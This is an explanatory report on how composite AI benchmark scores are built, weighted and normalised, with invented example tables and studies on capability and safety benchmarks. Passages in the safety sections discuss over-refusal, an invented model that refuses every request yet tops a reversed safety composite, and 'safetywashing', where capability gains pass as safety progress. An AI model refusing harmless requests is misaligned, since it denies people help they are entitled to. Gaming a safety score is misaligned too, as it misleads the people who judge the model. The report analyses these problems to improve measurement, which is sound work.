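# Composite scores in AI evaluation: weights, ceiling effects and what one number hides

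## What a composite score is and what it is used for

A composite score is a single number that combines the results of several tests. In AI evaluation, these are mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for grading a model's output. A new model is usually released with a long list of benchmark results, which few readers can keep in mind while comparing ten models. A composite makes the comparison easy, but it depends on decisions that the final number does not show, such as which tests to include and how much each should count. Those decisions can determine which model ranks first.

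Each test that enters the composite with a score of its own is a module. The usual way to merge modules is a weighted average:

C = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here s₁ to sₖ are one model's module scores, and the weights w₁ to wₖ add up to 1. With equal weights, the composite C is the plain average of the module scores. The model's profile is the same scores listed separately.

### An invented example

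In this invented example, three models, A, B and C, take four modules of 200 questions each. Each module score is the percentage of questions passed, so one question is worth half a percentage point.

| Model (invented) | Knowledge | Coding | Long tasks | Honesty under pressure | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 88 | 80 | 30 | 73.75 |
| B | 96 | 66 | 58 | 70 | 72.5 |
| C | 99 | 60 | 52 | 76 | 71.75 |

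The Knowledge module tests models on exam-style questions, Coding on programming problems, and Long tasks on jobs that would take a person hours. Honesty under pressure is the share of questions on which a model stays truthful while the user pushes for a different answer. Each row shows one model's four module scores, which are its profile, followed by its composite score in the last column. Choices made later in this report will change how the three models rank.

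### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Knowledge, Coding and Long tasks are capability modules, which test what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Honesty under pressure is a disposition module, which tests what a model tends to do. Much of the literature calls a disposition a "propensity". A model can have a capability without the disposition to use it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that can teach someone how to develop a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

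Dispositions also affect ordinary test results. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports experiments on four of them, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows little about. Differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in task performance between systems with similar capability profiles. For example, if two models know the same facts but one guesses when unsure and the other abstains, a test that counts only correct answers will favour the guesser.

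Dispositions are also hard to include in a weighted average because the formula treats more as better. That works for coding skill, but a model can have too much caution as well as too little. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which extends the work on those four tendencies to others, gives each test item both a lower and an upper bound on the tendency it measures. To include caution in a composite, a builder has to turn it into a measure where higher is better, such as the share of requests that a model handles correctly by helping with harmless ones and declining harmful ones.

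### Ranking, tracking, releasing

People use composite scores to rank models, to track progress over years, and sometimes to help decide whether a developer may release a model. A score that works well for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

A buyer choosing among the models on sale this month needs a composite score to rank them correctly, especially near the top. A score of 60 needn't mean anything by itself, provided every model took the same tests under the same conditions and the tests still separate the good ones. Release dates also matter. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a snapshot of a public leaderboard from 6 July 2026 and extracted the main factor that its benchmarks share. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor. A ranking of models released many months apart therefore largely reflects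 release date, so comparing models released around the same time is more useful to a buyer.

Tracking progress requires more of a composite score than ranking models does, because a point must represent the same amount of improvement every year. Otherwise, a reader can't use the scores to tell whether AI improved faster in 2026 than in 2024. Test builders keep replacing old tests with harder ones, so identical scores from different years may be based on different tests unless someone links the old tests to the new, as the research institute Epoch AI does statistically for its Epoch Capabilities Index. A ranking doesn't need this link if every model in it has taken the current tests.

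A release decision needs a separate answer for each danger. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for example, expects providers to go through a multi-step risk process for every major decision, such as releasing a new model or starting a large training run, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that providers must always assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Providers have to repeat the process until every risk they have identified is acceptable. An average is unsuitable for this because excellent results on three risks do not make the fourth acceptable. A high score on some modules, such as breaking into computer systems, also raises a model in a capability ranking but counts against releasing it.

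Finding no problems in the tests for each risk also doesn't prove that a system is safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

### A real composite: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis benchmarks models from many developers under uniform conditions and publishes the results. It also ran the leaderboard that Zhu studied. Its best-known product is the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, each worth 25%. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the following breakdown for version 5.0.1, from November 2026.

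| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Tasks or questions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work (25%) | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce documents for long business projects | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across simulated business apps | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer from long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes to real open-source software | 132 | 15% |
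| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks in a command-line terminal | 66 | 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Complete scientific research workflows in a terminal | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts, and abstain when unsure | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard academic questions | 1,000 | 10% |

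AA-Omniscience is one evaluation but supplies two modules of the index. Accuracy, the proportion of correct answers, has a weight of 10%, and the non-hallucination rate, one minus the hallucination rate, has a weight of 5%. The evaluations also contain very different numbers of tasks, so a single task affects the index more in some than in others. CritPt and HLE-Diamond have the same weight, but solving one more CritPt physics problem on every attempt adds a quarter of a point to the index, while answering one more HLE-Diamond question correctly adds a hundredth of a point.

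Nearly everything in the table measures capability. The clear exception is the non-hallucination rate, which measures a disposition and makes up 5% of the total (CSET gives the tendency to hallucinate as its example of a propensity). AutomationBench-AA also captures something like a disposition, because a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks any guardrail, although it may do so out of clumsiness as easily as from a bad habit. None of the nine evaluations is about refusing harmful requests. Model A from the invented example, which scored 30 on honesty under pressure, could do very well on an index like this.

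Artificial Analysis describes the index as a "helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence". It says the index may not apply directly to every use case, but is confident that no other existing metric is a more useful synthesis for comparing models.

### One trait or a bundle

The nine evaluations in the table look more like a bundle of things that AI users care about than measures of one quantity, although the phrase "overall language model intelligence" suggests a single quantity. Psychologists have terms for this difference. Edwards and Bagozzi (2000), in *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures*, call measures reflective when they are manifestations of an underlying construct, so that a change in the construct changes the measures. They call measures formative when the measures make up the construct. Their standard example of a formative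 case is socioeconomic status, which researchers define in terms of occupation, education and income.

In a reflective model each module score has the form

sᵢ = aᵢ + λᵢθ + eᵢ

where θ is the trait, λᵢ is how strongly module i responds to it, aᵢ is a constant and eᵢ is everything else, including luck. Nobody observes θ directly. The composite is an estimate of it, and the estimate can be wrong. A formative composite of the plain sort is simply the weighted sum C from the beginning of this section. It has no error term, because there is nothing behind the sum for it to miss. (The module scores can still be noisy, of course.) Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, stress that the coefficients in such a sum are weights and not causal effects, and that the items need not share a concept. They keep these apart from "causal indicators", which do share a concept and which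 influence a latent variable without fully determining it. Other writers often call both kinds formative. An index with published weights, such as the one from Artificial Analysis, is a weighted sum in the strict sense, whatever its users take it to measure.

This distinction affects how to read a leaderboard. Suppose a developer trains a model hard on terminal work, and its Terminal-Bench score rises by 20 points while its other scores stay the same. The index rises by 2 points. If the index is an estimate of general intelligence, most of that rise is error, because it comes from a change specific to one module. If the index defines a bundle, the model has become better at something in the bundle, and the 2 points correctly measure that improvement.

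Modules that reflect one trait should agree with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics benchmarks. If they all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge, and that convergence should be partly specific to mathematics. Researchers call these requirements convergent and discriminant validity. Modules of one trait are also roughly interchangeable, so dropping one makes the score somewhat less precise but doesn't change its meaning. In a bundle, the modules don't need to correlate, but they do need to cover everything the score is meant to include. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) quote an older warning that "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct".

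Many benchmark builders offer no evidence that their benchmark measures what they say it does. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, found any such evidence in only 53.4% of the articles, according to Zhu's summary.

A single trait explains scores on capability modules fairly well. Zhu had scores for 96 model configurations on all twelve benchmarks, a set that predates version 5 of the index. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79, and the standard tests for the number of factors found one. Zhu then predicted scores on benchmarks of paid professional work from the rest of the set. A simple mean of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain reversed when Zhu used tree-based prediction methods instead of linear ones. Still, it suggests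 that one number leaves a little out even when the modules correlate this strongly.

A composite score is harder to interpret as a measure of one trait when it covers dispositions, such as safety, as well as capabilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of reasoning and of knowledge ranked the models so similarly that the two concepts were hard to tell apart. Safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly, even when they shared a label. Models that scored better at refusing harmful requests tended to score worse on tests of over-refusal, which penalise a model for refusing harmless ones, so no single trait of "safety" could raise both scores. Desai and colleagues note that many safety concepts may have several dimensions, so they do not conclude that the tests are bad. They point to the APGAR score for newborn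 babies, which combines five distinct indicators that need not correlate with one another.

Correlations cannot decide the issue on their own, however. Edwards and Bagozzi note that the parts of a bundle may happen to correlate just as measures of one trait would, and Bollen and Bauldry say that no definitive statistical test exists. Fitting a more refined model doesn't solve the problem. In *Formative and Reflective Models*, Stenner, Burdick and Stone make the same point about Rasch analysis, a simple form of item response theory, which estimates test difficulty and the test-taker's ability together. The decision therefore rests largely on a thought experiment about whether a change in the trait would have to move all the modules.

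Artificial Analysis also publishes composites that are plainly bundles of separate measures. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for particular professions, built largely from the same evaluations and weighted by how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks. AutomationBench-AA makes up 5% of both the Intelligence Index and the Legal Index, but 35% of the strategy and operations index. The non-hallucination rate makes up 15% of the Legal Index, whose description mentions invented case citations, and 5% of the strategy and operations index. One model could therefore rank above another on one of these indexes and below it on the other, without an error in either index.

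Some methodologists still distrust formative measurement, in which the parts define the composite. *Reconsidering Formative Measurement* concludes that it is not an equally attractive alternative to reflective measurement, partly because of a problem called interpretational confounding. Edwards and Bagozzi describe a version of this problem in which researchers choose weights so that the composite best predicts some outcome, which makes its meaning depend on the outcome as much as on the parts. The objection is strong in theory testing, where the weights are usually estimated from the data. It is much weaker against an index whose builder fixes the weights in advance and publishes them, because its meaning then stays the same. But the builder then has to justify the weights on grounds other than fit to the data, including equal weights such as 25% per category.

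## Deciding which modules belong in one score

A builder can decide which modules to combine by checking, in order, whether a higher score means "better" on every module, whether the modules duplicate one another, and whether models that score high on one module tend to score low on another. The first check takes only some thought, but the other two require scores from many models on every module, and their results depend on which models are included.

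### Does a higher score mean "better" on every module?

Some modules measure something bad, such as the share of attacks on a model that succeed. A builder can reverse such a share by subtracting it from 1. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of safety tests, replaced the proportion of successful attacks with the proportion of failed ones.

Subtraction doesn't help when a model can reach the top score by behaving badly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests that show the problem. HarmBench gives a model credit for refusing harmful requests, so a model that refuses every request gets full marks. OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for answering requests that only look harmful, so a model can get full marks by answering everything. A higher score on either test is better if nothing else changes. A builder should therefore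 ask what the crudest way to score 100 on each module is, and whether another module in the composite would penalise a model for it.

Whether a higher score is better can also depend on the purpose. Skill at breaking into computer systems counts in a model's favor in a capability ranking but against it in a release decision, so a total that includes a module testing this skill can't serve both purposes.

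### Do the modules repeat one another?

Two modules repeat each other when they rank models in nearly the same order, and an average then counts what they have in common twice. If the builder of the invented example added a second coding test, and the three models got the same scores on it as on the first, the average would count coding twice.

| Modules in the plain average (invented) | A | B | C | Order |
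|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 73.75 | 72.5 | 71.75 | A, B, C |
| Coding counted twice | 76.6 | 71.2 | 69.4 | A, B, C |
| Long tasks left out | 71.7 | 77.3 | 78.3 | C, B, A |

Coding now makes up two fifths of the total. A's lead over B widens from 1.25 to 5.4 points without any new information about either model.

The last row shows that the original four modules already contained a repetition. Every model scores exactly 8 points lower on Long tasks than on Coding, so the correlation between these modules is 1. A ranks first only when the average includes both, and it falls to last without Long tasks. Three models are far too few to establish that two tests measure the same thing, and a builder may want hours-long jobs in the score for their own sake.

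With dozens of models and modules, a builder needs a statistic for this. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, propose effective dimensionality, or ED. The calculation starts from a table with one row per task (or per test) and one column per model. Subtracting each row's mean removes differences in difficulty and leaves the differences between models. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, then finds the independent axes along which the models differ and gives each axis a singular value σ. The square of σ is proportional to the variance along that axis. From these squares,

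ED = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ = 1 / Σpᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies along axis i. If one axis holds all the variance, ED is 1. If k axes hold equal shares, ED is k. A weak second axis adds little: with shares of 90% and 10%, ED is 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. For two standardised modules (rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1) with correlation r, the formula reduces to 2/(1 + r²). Two unrelated modules come to 2 axes, and two with a correlation of 0.96 come to 1.04.

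Sha and Zhao applied ED to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which ranked models by their average score on six tests. Across 4,576 models, ED was 1.66, so the six tests behaved like about 1.7 axes. It ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 in seven subpopulations. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.96, was BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a test of exam questions in 14 subjects. Leaving out MMLU-Pro changed ED by less than 0.02, while leaving out IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, changed it by 0.30, the most of any test.

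A near-duplicate can still change the ranking a good deal. Without MMLU-Pro, the leading model dropped to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places, although nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten. (The leader also changed in many of Sha and Zhao's trials with random weights.)

The names of tests and categories are a poor guide to repetition. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models use software functions, lists 20 categories. Sha and Zhao found that these fall into seven groups and that the question-level ED was only 1.5. MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects had an ED of 1.1, and its mathematics and physics scores correlated at 0.99. BigCodeBench covers only practical coding but had an ED of 29.

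That 29 is somewhat too high, because pass/fail data inflate ED. When Sha and Zhao compared BigCodeBench with randomly shuffled data, only eight or nine axes stood out, and only one or two of these reappeared reliably when they split the models into halves. They treat ED as an upper limit for screening and advise against reading it as a count of abilities. ED is also unaffected by the sign of a correlation, because the formula squares r. Two modules that rank models in opposite orders look as redundant as two duplicates, so a builder has to check the correlations as well.

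Sha and Zhao suggest considering whether to drop one of any two tests that correlate above 0.9, and adding a new test only if it correlates below 0.7 with every test already in the suite. The second rule is demanding, since the average pair of benchmarks in Zhu's data correlates at 0.79 and would fail it. It suits a builder who wants to cover a lot of ground with few tests, but a builder whose modules are repeated measures of one trait wants high correlations.

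In a bundle, the simplest remedy is to average the two similar tests into one module with one weight. This keeps all the questions, which reduces noise, and stops the pair from counting twice. Sha and Zhao raise the possibility that two tests measure different abilities that current models happen to have to the same degree. Averaging guards against this, because the composite will still reflect the difference if a developer later trains a model for only one of these abilities.

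### How far capability tests share one factor

Several studies from 2026 suggest that capability tests overlap heavily. Zhu's single factor is one sign of this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar factor across ten Artificial Analysis benchmarks and 156 models. It explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark depended on it strongly. According to Zhu, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found one factor that explained 72% of the variance shared by the tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

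Capability tests agree partly because newer and larger models tend to be better at everything. Zhu removed the effect of release date from each benchmark and refitted the factors. The first factor's part of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no drop. Zhu also reports that in the Open LLM Leaderboard study, removing the effect of scale lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of the same size and age, capability tests probably still agree, but less closely than they do across a leaderboard of old and new models.

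The common factor may be weakening at the frontier, but this is less certain. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed model scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The leading axis accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% in the following months, and 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. These figures are based on eight, seven and four models respectively. Four models can differ along at most three axes, so the leading axis would account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores were. Krakauer presents the decline as provisional.

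Sha and Zhao have better data on a related point. They sorted the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by total score and calculated ED in groups of 500. ED was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle, and rose again to 2.52 among the strongest. They ran a resampling test and found that the rise was unlikely to be due to chance. They sorted the models by strength, not date, so the result doesn't confirm Krakauer's trend, but the best models on that leaderboard did differ from one another in more ways than those just below them.

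Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined what the general factor leaves out. They compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on the same leaderboard. Their preferred structure has one general factor plus a separate remainder for each benchmark. It predicted held-back answers with an accuracy of 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.90 for a general factor alone. Ranking the models by their estimated general factor gave an order that correlated at 0.86 with the published one. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did. The estimate also corrects for who submitted a model and how it was trained, so the remainders can't account for all of the change in ranking.

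Capability modules can share one score with little loss of information when the models differ widely. A buyer choosing among the five best models should check how the modules correlate among models at that level.

### Do the modules pull against one another?

When two modules correlate negatively, their sum can't follow both of them closely. It is possible to work out how closely. Take two standardised modules s₁ and s₂ with correlation r, and add them to get c = s₁ + s₂. Then

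Var(c) = 1 + 1 + 2r = 2(1 + r)

Cov(c, s₁) = 1 + r

corr(c, s₁) = (1 + r) / √(2(1 + r)) = √((1 + r)/2)

The correlation with s₂ is the same by symmetry. Giving one module more weight raises the sum's correlation with that module and lowers its correlation with the other, so no pair of positive weights can push both correlations above √((1 + r)/2). If the modules are drawn as two arrows with r as the cosine of the angle between them, the composite is an arrow between the two, and the best compromise lies halfway.

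With r = 0.96 the limit is 0.99, and with unrelated modules it is 0.71. Sha and Zhao, who prove the same result, apply it to a case with r = −0.64. The tests are MATH, which consists of hard mathematics problems, and MuSR, which tests a looser kind of reasoning. The limit is √(0.36/2), or 0.42, so the best compromise explains only 18% of the differences between models on either test. (Their −0.64 is a correlation between ranks, so the limit is exact for a sum of ranks and approximate for a sum of scores.)

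Conflict between modules also makes a composite noisier. With r = −0.64, the real differences between models largely cancel, and the sum has a variance of only 0.72, compared with 2 for unrelated modules. Chance errors don't cancel this way. If independent noise makes up a tenth of each module's variance, it contributes 0.2 of the 0.72, or 28% of the sum's variance.

The correlation of −0.64 between MATH and MuSR comes from 188 models with public detailed scores, many of them well known. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation was +0.50. Sha and Zhao mainly attribute the change of sign to model size. Large models beat small ones on both tests, so the scores correlate positively when models range from very small to very large. Of the 188 models, 111 had between 14 and 35 billion parameters, and the correlation among those was −0.68. A relationship that reverses when groups are pooled is known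 as Simpson's paradox.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though. When Sha and Zhao held size constant, the correlation was still +0.32 on the full leaderboard and about −0.63 among the 188 models. It was also positive in all seven of their subpopulations, some of which were defined by size. Something else about the 188 must matter, and Sha and Zhao allow that it could be how the models came to be in the sample or how developers trained them.

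Results from Hardy and colleagues make training a plausible explanation for why benchmark scores diverge. They estimated how seven categories of training and design relate to the part of each benchmark score that remains after removing the general factor. In six of the seven, the estimates for MATH and MuSR had opposite signs. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with much higher scores on the part specific to IFEval and lower scores on the part specific to MuSR. But several of the MuSR estimates were unstable, and none of the results come from a controlled training experiment.

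A builder should calculate correlations between modules using the models that the composite will rank. If those models are all of similar size, a positive correlation from a leaderboard of mixed sizes may be misleading, and so may a negative one from a few famous models.

In the invented example, Honesty under pressure ranks the models C, B, A, the exact reverse of their order on Coding and Long tasks. The plain average follows the two capability modules, which have large gaps between the models, and leaving out Long tasks was enough to reverse its ranking. A duplicate module changes little when the modules agree, but when they conflict, the number of similar modules on each side can decide which model ranks first.

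### What safety tests have in common

Safety tests conflict with each other much more often than capability tests do. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran eight safety benchmarks on 192 models, estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark, and looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. For ten capability benchmarks, one factor explained 75%.

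The three factors are called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Three refusal tests, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, lie at one end of refusal strictness, and OR-Bench-Hard lies at the other. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, forms the truthfulness factor together with Do-Not-Answer. AdvBench and Health-ORSC form the contextual harm factor. Five of the eight benchmarks nominally test whether models refuse harmful requests, but they are spread over all three factors.

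Different criteria gave different numbers of factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only the presence of at least two as firmly established. Another reason to be careful about contextual harm is that the agreement between AdvBench and Health-ORSC may be partly due to their scoring method. They are the only two of the eight that score answers by searching for fixed strings of text.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal, correlate at 0.89 with each other and at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests. The three correlations average −0.18. These figures imply that an equally weighted sum of the three standardised scores correlates at more than 0.8 with each refusal test and at about −0.3 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models that are better at answering harmless requests therefore tend to get a lower total, even though OR-Bench-Hard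 has a positive weight. Merging the two refusal tests first, then giving the merged score and OR-Bench-Hard half the weight each, removes this bias. But by the limit derived above, the total can then correlate at only about 0.36 with either of them.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard so that a higher score meant stricter refusal on all three tests. The average correlation between the tests rose from −0.18 to +0.78. The composite also became easier to estimate. A selection of 25 questions reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79 before the reversal.

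The reversed composite is coherent, but refusing harmless requests raises a model's score. As an illustration, one hypothetical model refuses everything, and another handles 90% of requests correctly on every test.

| Invented model | Refusal test 1 | Refusal test 2 | Harmless requests answered | Plain average | Average with the last test reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 66.7 | 100 |
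| Handles 90% correctly | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 63.3 |

The reversed composite ranks the useless model first. It measures strictness well, but as a safety score it fails the check on direction. The plain average ranks these two models correctly. Its parts agree poorly, but they need to agree only if the score is meant to measure a single trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't present the reversal as a complete answer either. They warn that a model can raise an aggregate safety score by refusing indiscriminately, and they recommend reporting distinct abilities separately.

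A single module that measures the share of requests a model handles correctly avoids the reversal, but it still involves a choice of weights, because the mix of requests sets them. If 80% of the requests are harmful, a model that refuses everything scores 80.

### Safety tests that mostly track capability

A safety module can also measure much the same thing as the capability modules. Ren and colleagues argued in 2024 that many safety benchmarks do this, and that it makes "safetywashing" possible, by which they mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They gave each model a capability score using the main axis of variation across twelve capability benchmarks, which accounted for about 71% of the variance among 26 chat models. They then correlated this score with each safety benchmark and counted any correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks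 had an average correlation of 0.675.

Two tests that developers used to measure alignment had high correlations with capability: 0.79 for MT-Bench, which scores conversations for qualities that people prefer, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Both correlated almost equally with the amount of computation used to train the models. A composite that lists such a test under "safety" counts capability again, and a developer can raise the safety component just by training a larger model.

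A safety property can be real even if its scores correlate highly with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, and someone deploying a system has good reason to want fewer of them. The correlation matters when the score is supposed to show whether safety work achieved anything beyond what scale would have achieved. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since a test that produced random scores would also have one. The two alignment tests are also easy to criticize for correlating with capability, because people generally prefer answers from more capable models.

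The 2026 results restrict how far the argument can extend. If two tests correlate at r, no third quantity, whether a weighted sum or capability, can correlate above √((1 + r)/2) with both. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of −0.56 between AHB and TruthfulQA, so capability can't correlate above 0.47 with both of them. For OR-Bench-Hard and either of the two refusal tests in the composite, the limit is between about 0.34 and 0.41. Among those models, at least one test in each pair must therefore correlate fairly weakly or negatively with capability, though the other may still follow it closely. The weak agreement among safety benchmarks that Desai and colleagues found also makes it unlikely that capability drives most of them.

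Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would be independent of capability, though they didn't claim that capability drives all of them. They recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. A builder can likewise correlate each disposition module with the average of the capability modules. In the invented example, Honesty under pressure correlates negatively with that average, so it clearly measures something the other modules don't.

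## Bringing unlike scores to a common scale

The modules in the invented example all produce percentages, but other modules produce a judge's mark from 1 to 10 or a rating from head-to-head comparisons. Even two percentages may not be comparable, because blind guessing averages 50% on true-or-false questions, while 50% on research-level physics problems can be an excellent result. Normalisation converts module scores to a common scale before the builder combines them.

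Most methods subtract one number from the score and divide by another:

x = (s − a) / b

Here s is a model's score on the module, a is the score that becomes 0, and b is the number of points that make up one unit of the new scale. The methods differ mainly in how they set a and b. In a weighted average, only b affects the ranking. If two models score s and s′ on a module with weight w, the module adds w(s − s′)/b to the difference between their composites, and a cancels out. A smaller b makes every point on that module count for more, so the choice of scale partly determines how much weight each module has.

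### Raw percentages

With a = 0 and b = 100, percentages become fractions but are otherwise unchanged. Anyone can check the result, and a model's score doesn't depend on which other models took the tests. The plain average used so far, which gives the order A, B, C, uses this scaling.

The drawback is that a point can mean different things on different tests. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, notes that leading models score between about 50% and 80% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, run from 40% to 99%. Hudson concludes that a weighted average of such scores means little, which seems too strong, because a builder who cares about the share of tasks a model completes can defend raw percentages. But the modules with the widest spread dominate the average. In the invented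 example, Knowledge can separate two models' averages by at most 0.75 points, while Honesty under pressure can separate them by 11.5.

### Correcting for guessing

Multiple-choice tests give some credit for luck. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, with a chance g of being right each time. Its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)g

and solving for k gives

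k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

The correction therefore sets a to the chance level and b to the distance from there to a perfect score. Version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard adopted this correction. In the example from Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, a model that scores 60% on GPQA, where each question has four options, gets a corrected score of 46.67. MuSR has three parts with two, five and three options per question, so the leaderboard corrects each part separately and then averages them. Raw scores of 70, 40 and 60 become 40, 25 and 40, which average 35. The raw 70 and 60 get the same corrected score because guessing is easier with two options than with three.

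The correction for chance doubles every gap between models on a two-option test. It enlarges gaps by a third with four options and by a ninth with ten, and does not change gaps on open-answer tests. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* acknowledges that this amounts to changing the weights. The correction also changed which tests looked hardest, from MATH and MMLU-Pro by raw averages to MATH and GPQA, because most models of the time scored close to chance on GPQA.

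The leaderboard sets scores below chance to 0, which can change a ranking. Hugging Face describes two weak models that take an open-answer test and a two-option test. The first model scores 0 on the open-answer test and 52 on the two-option test, and the second scores 10 and 40. Their raw averages are 26 and 25. Under the leaderboard's formula, the 52 becomes 4 and the 40 becomes 0, so the averages become 2 and 5 and the second model moves ahead. If scores below chance were not set to 0, the 40 would become −20 and the second model would stay behind with an average of −5.

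Hugging Face treats the 40 as the result of unlucky guessing, which is plausible on a short test. On 200 questions, however, a guesser's score typically varies by only about 3.5 points around 50, so bad luck would rarely produce a 40. The grader may be misreading the format of the model's answers, and a builder should check for this before clipping the score.

The formula also assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A model that knows no answers but can always rule out two of four options will score about 50%, and the correction credits it with knowing a third of them.

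If the Knowledge questions in the invented example have four options each, the corrected averages are 73.5 for A, 72.2 for B and 71.7 for C, and the order stays the same. With two options, B and C tie at 71.5.

### Min-max over the models tested

Min-max normalisation gives 0 to the lowest score among the models tested and 1 to the highest:

x = (s − min) / (max − min)

It works with any unit and makes every module span the same range. The invented example then looks quite different.

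| Model (invented) | Knowledge | Coding | Long tasks | Honesty under pressure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |
| B | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

B and C have swapped places. The 3-point spread in Knowledge now counts as much as the 46-point spread in Honesty under pressure, so one Knowledge question is worth about 15 times as much as one Honesty question. C leads B by six Knowledge questions out of 200, and that puts C at the top of the module's rescaled range and B at the bottom. Part of such a small spread near the top of a test may be noise, and min-max scaling stretches the noise along with any real difference.

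Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses min-max scaling to build a capability score for 18 models, some of which it tested both with and without extended reasoning. Half the weight goes to general benchmarks and half to benchmarks specific to a risk area, where there are any. The models scored between 13.5 and 35.5 on BigCodeBench, and between 6.7 and 86.7 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition. Min-max scaling converts both ranges to 0 to 1, so a point on BigCodeBench counts 3.6 times as much as a point on AIME.

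The ends of the new scale have no fixed meaning either. In the lab's table, the lowest HumanEval score (72%) and the lowest AIME score (6.7%) both become 0. A reader who sees only the normalised scores can't tell that one 0 stands for solving most of the problems and the other for solving almost none.

### Z-scores

A z-score is a model's distance from the average of all the models, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how far scores typically lie from their average, so

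z = (s − mean) / standard deviation

With z-scoring, every model's score affects a and b, whereas min-max uses only the highest and lowest scores. One odd result therefore distorts the scale less when there are dozens of models, but it can still change b a great deal when there are only three or four. In the invented example, the average z-scores are 0.27 for A, 0.08 for C and −0.35 for B, the same order as under min-max.

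Hudson uses z-scores as the last step in a system that covers 288 models and 452 benchmarks. The system groups the benchmarks by the kind of work they test and, within each group, treats every benchmark as a series of matches in which the higher-scoring of two models wins. It uses the results to calculate Elo ratings, a method best known from chess. It then converts each rating to 50 + 10z, so 50 is the average model and 60 is one standard deviation above average. Models don't all need to have taken the same benchmarks, because a missing score only means fewer matches.

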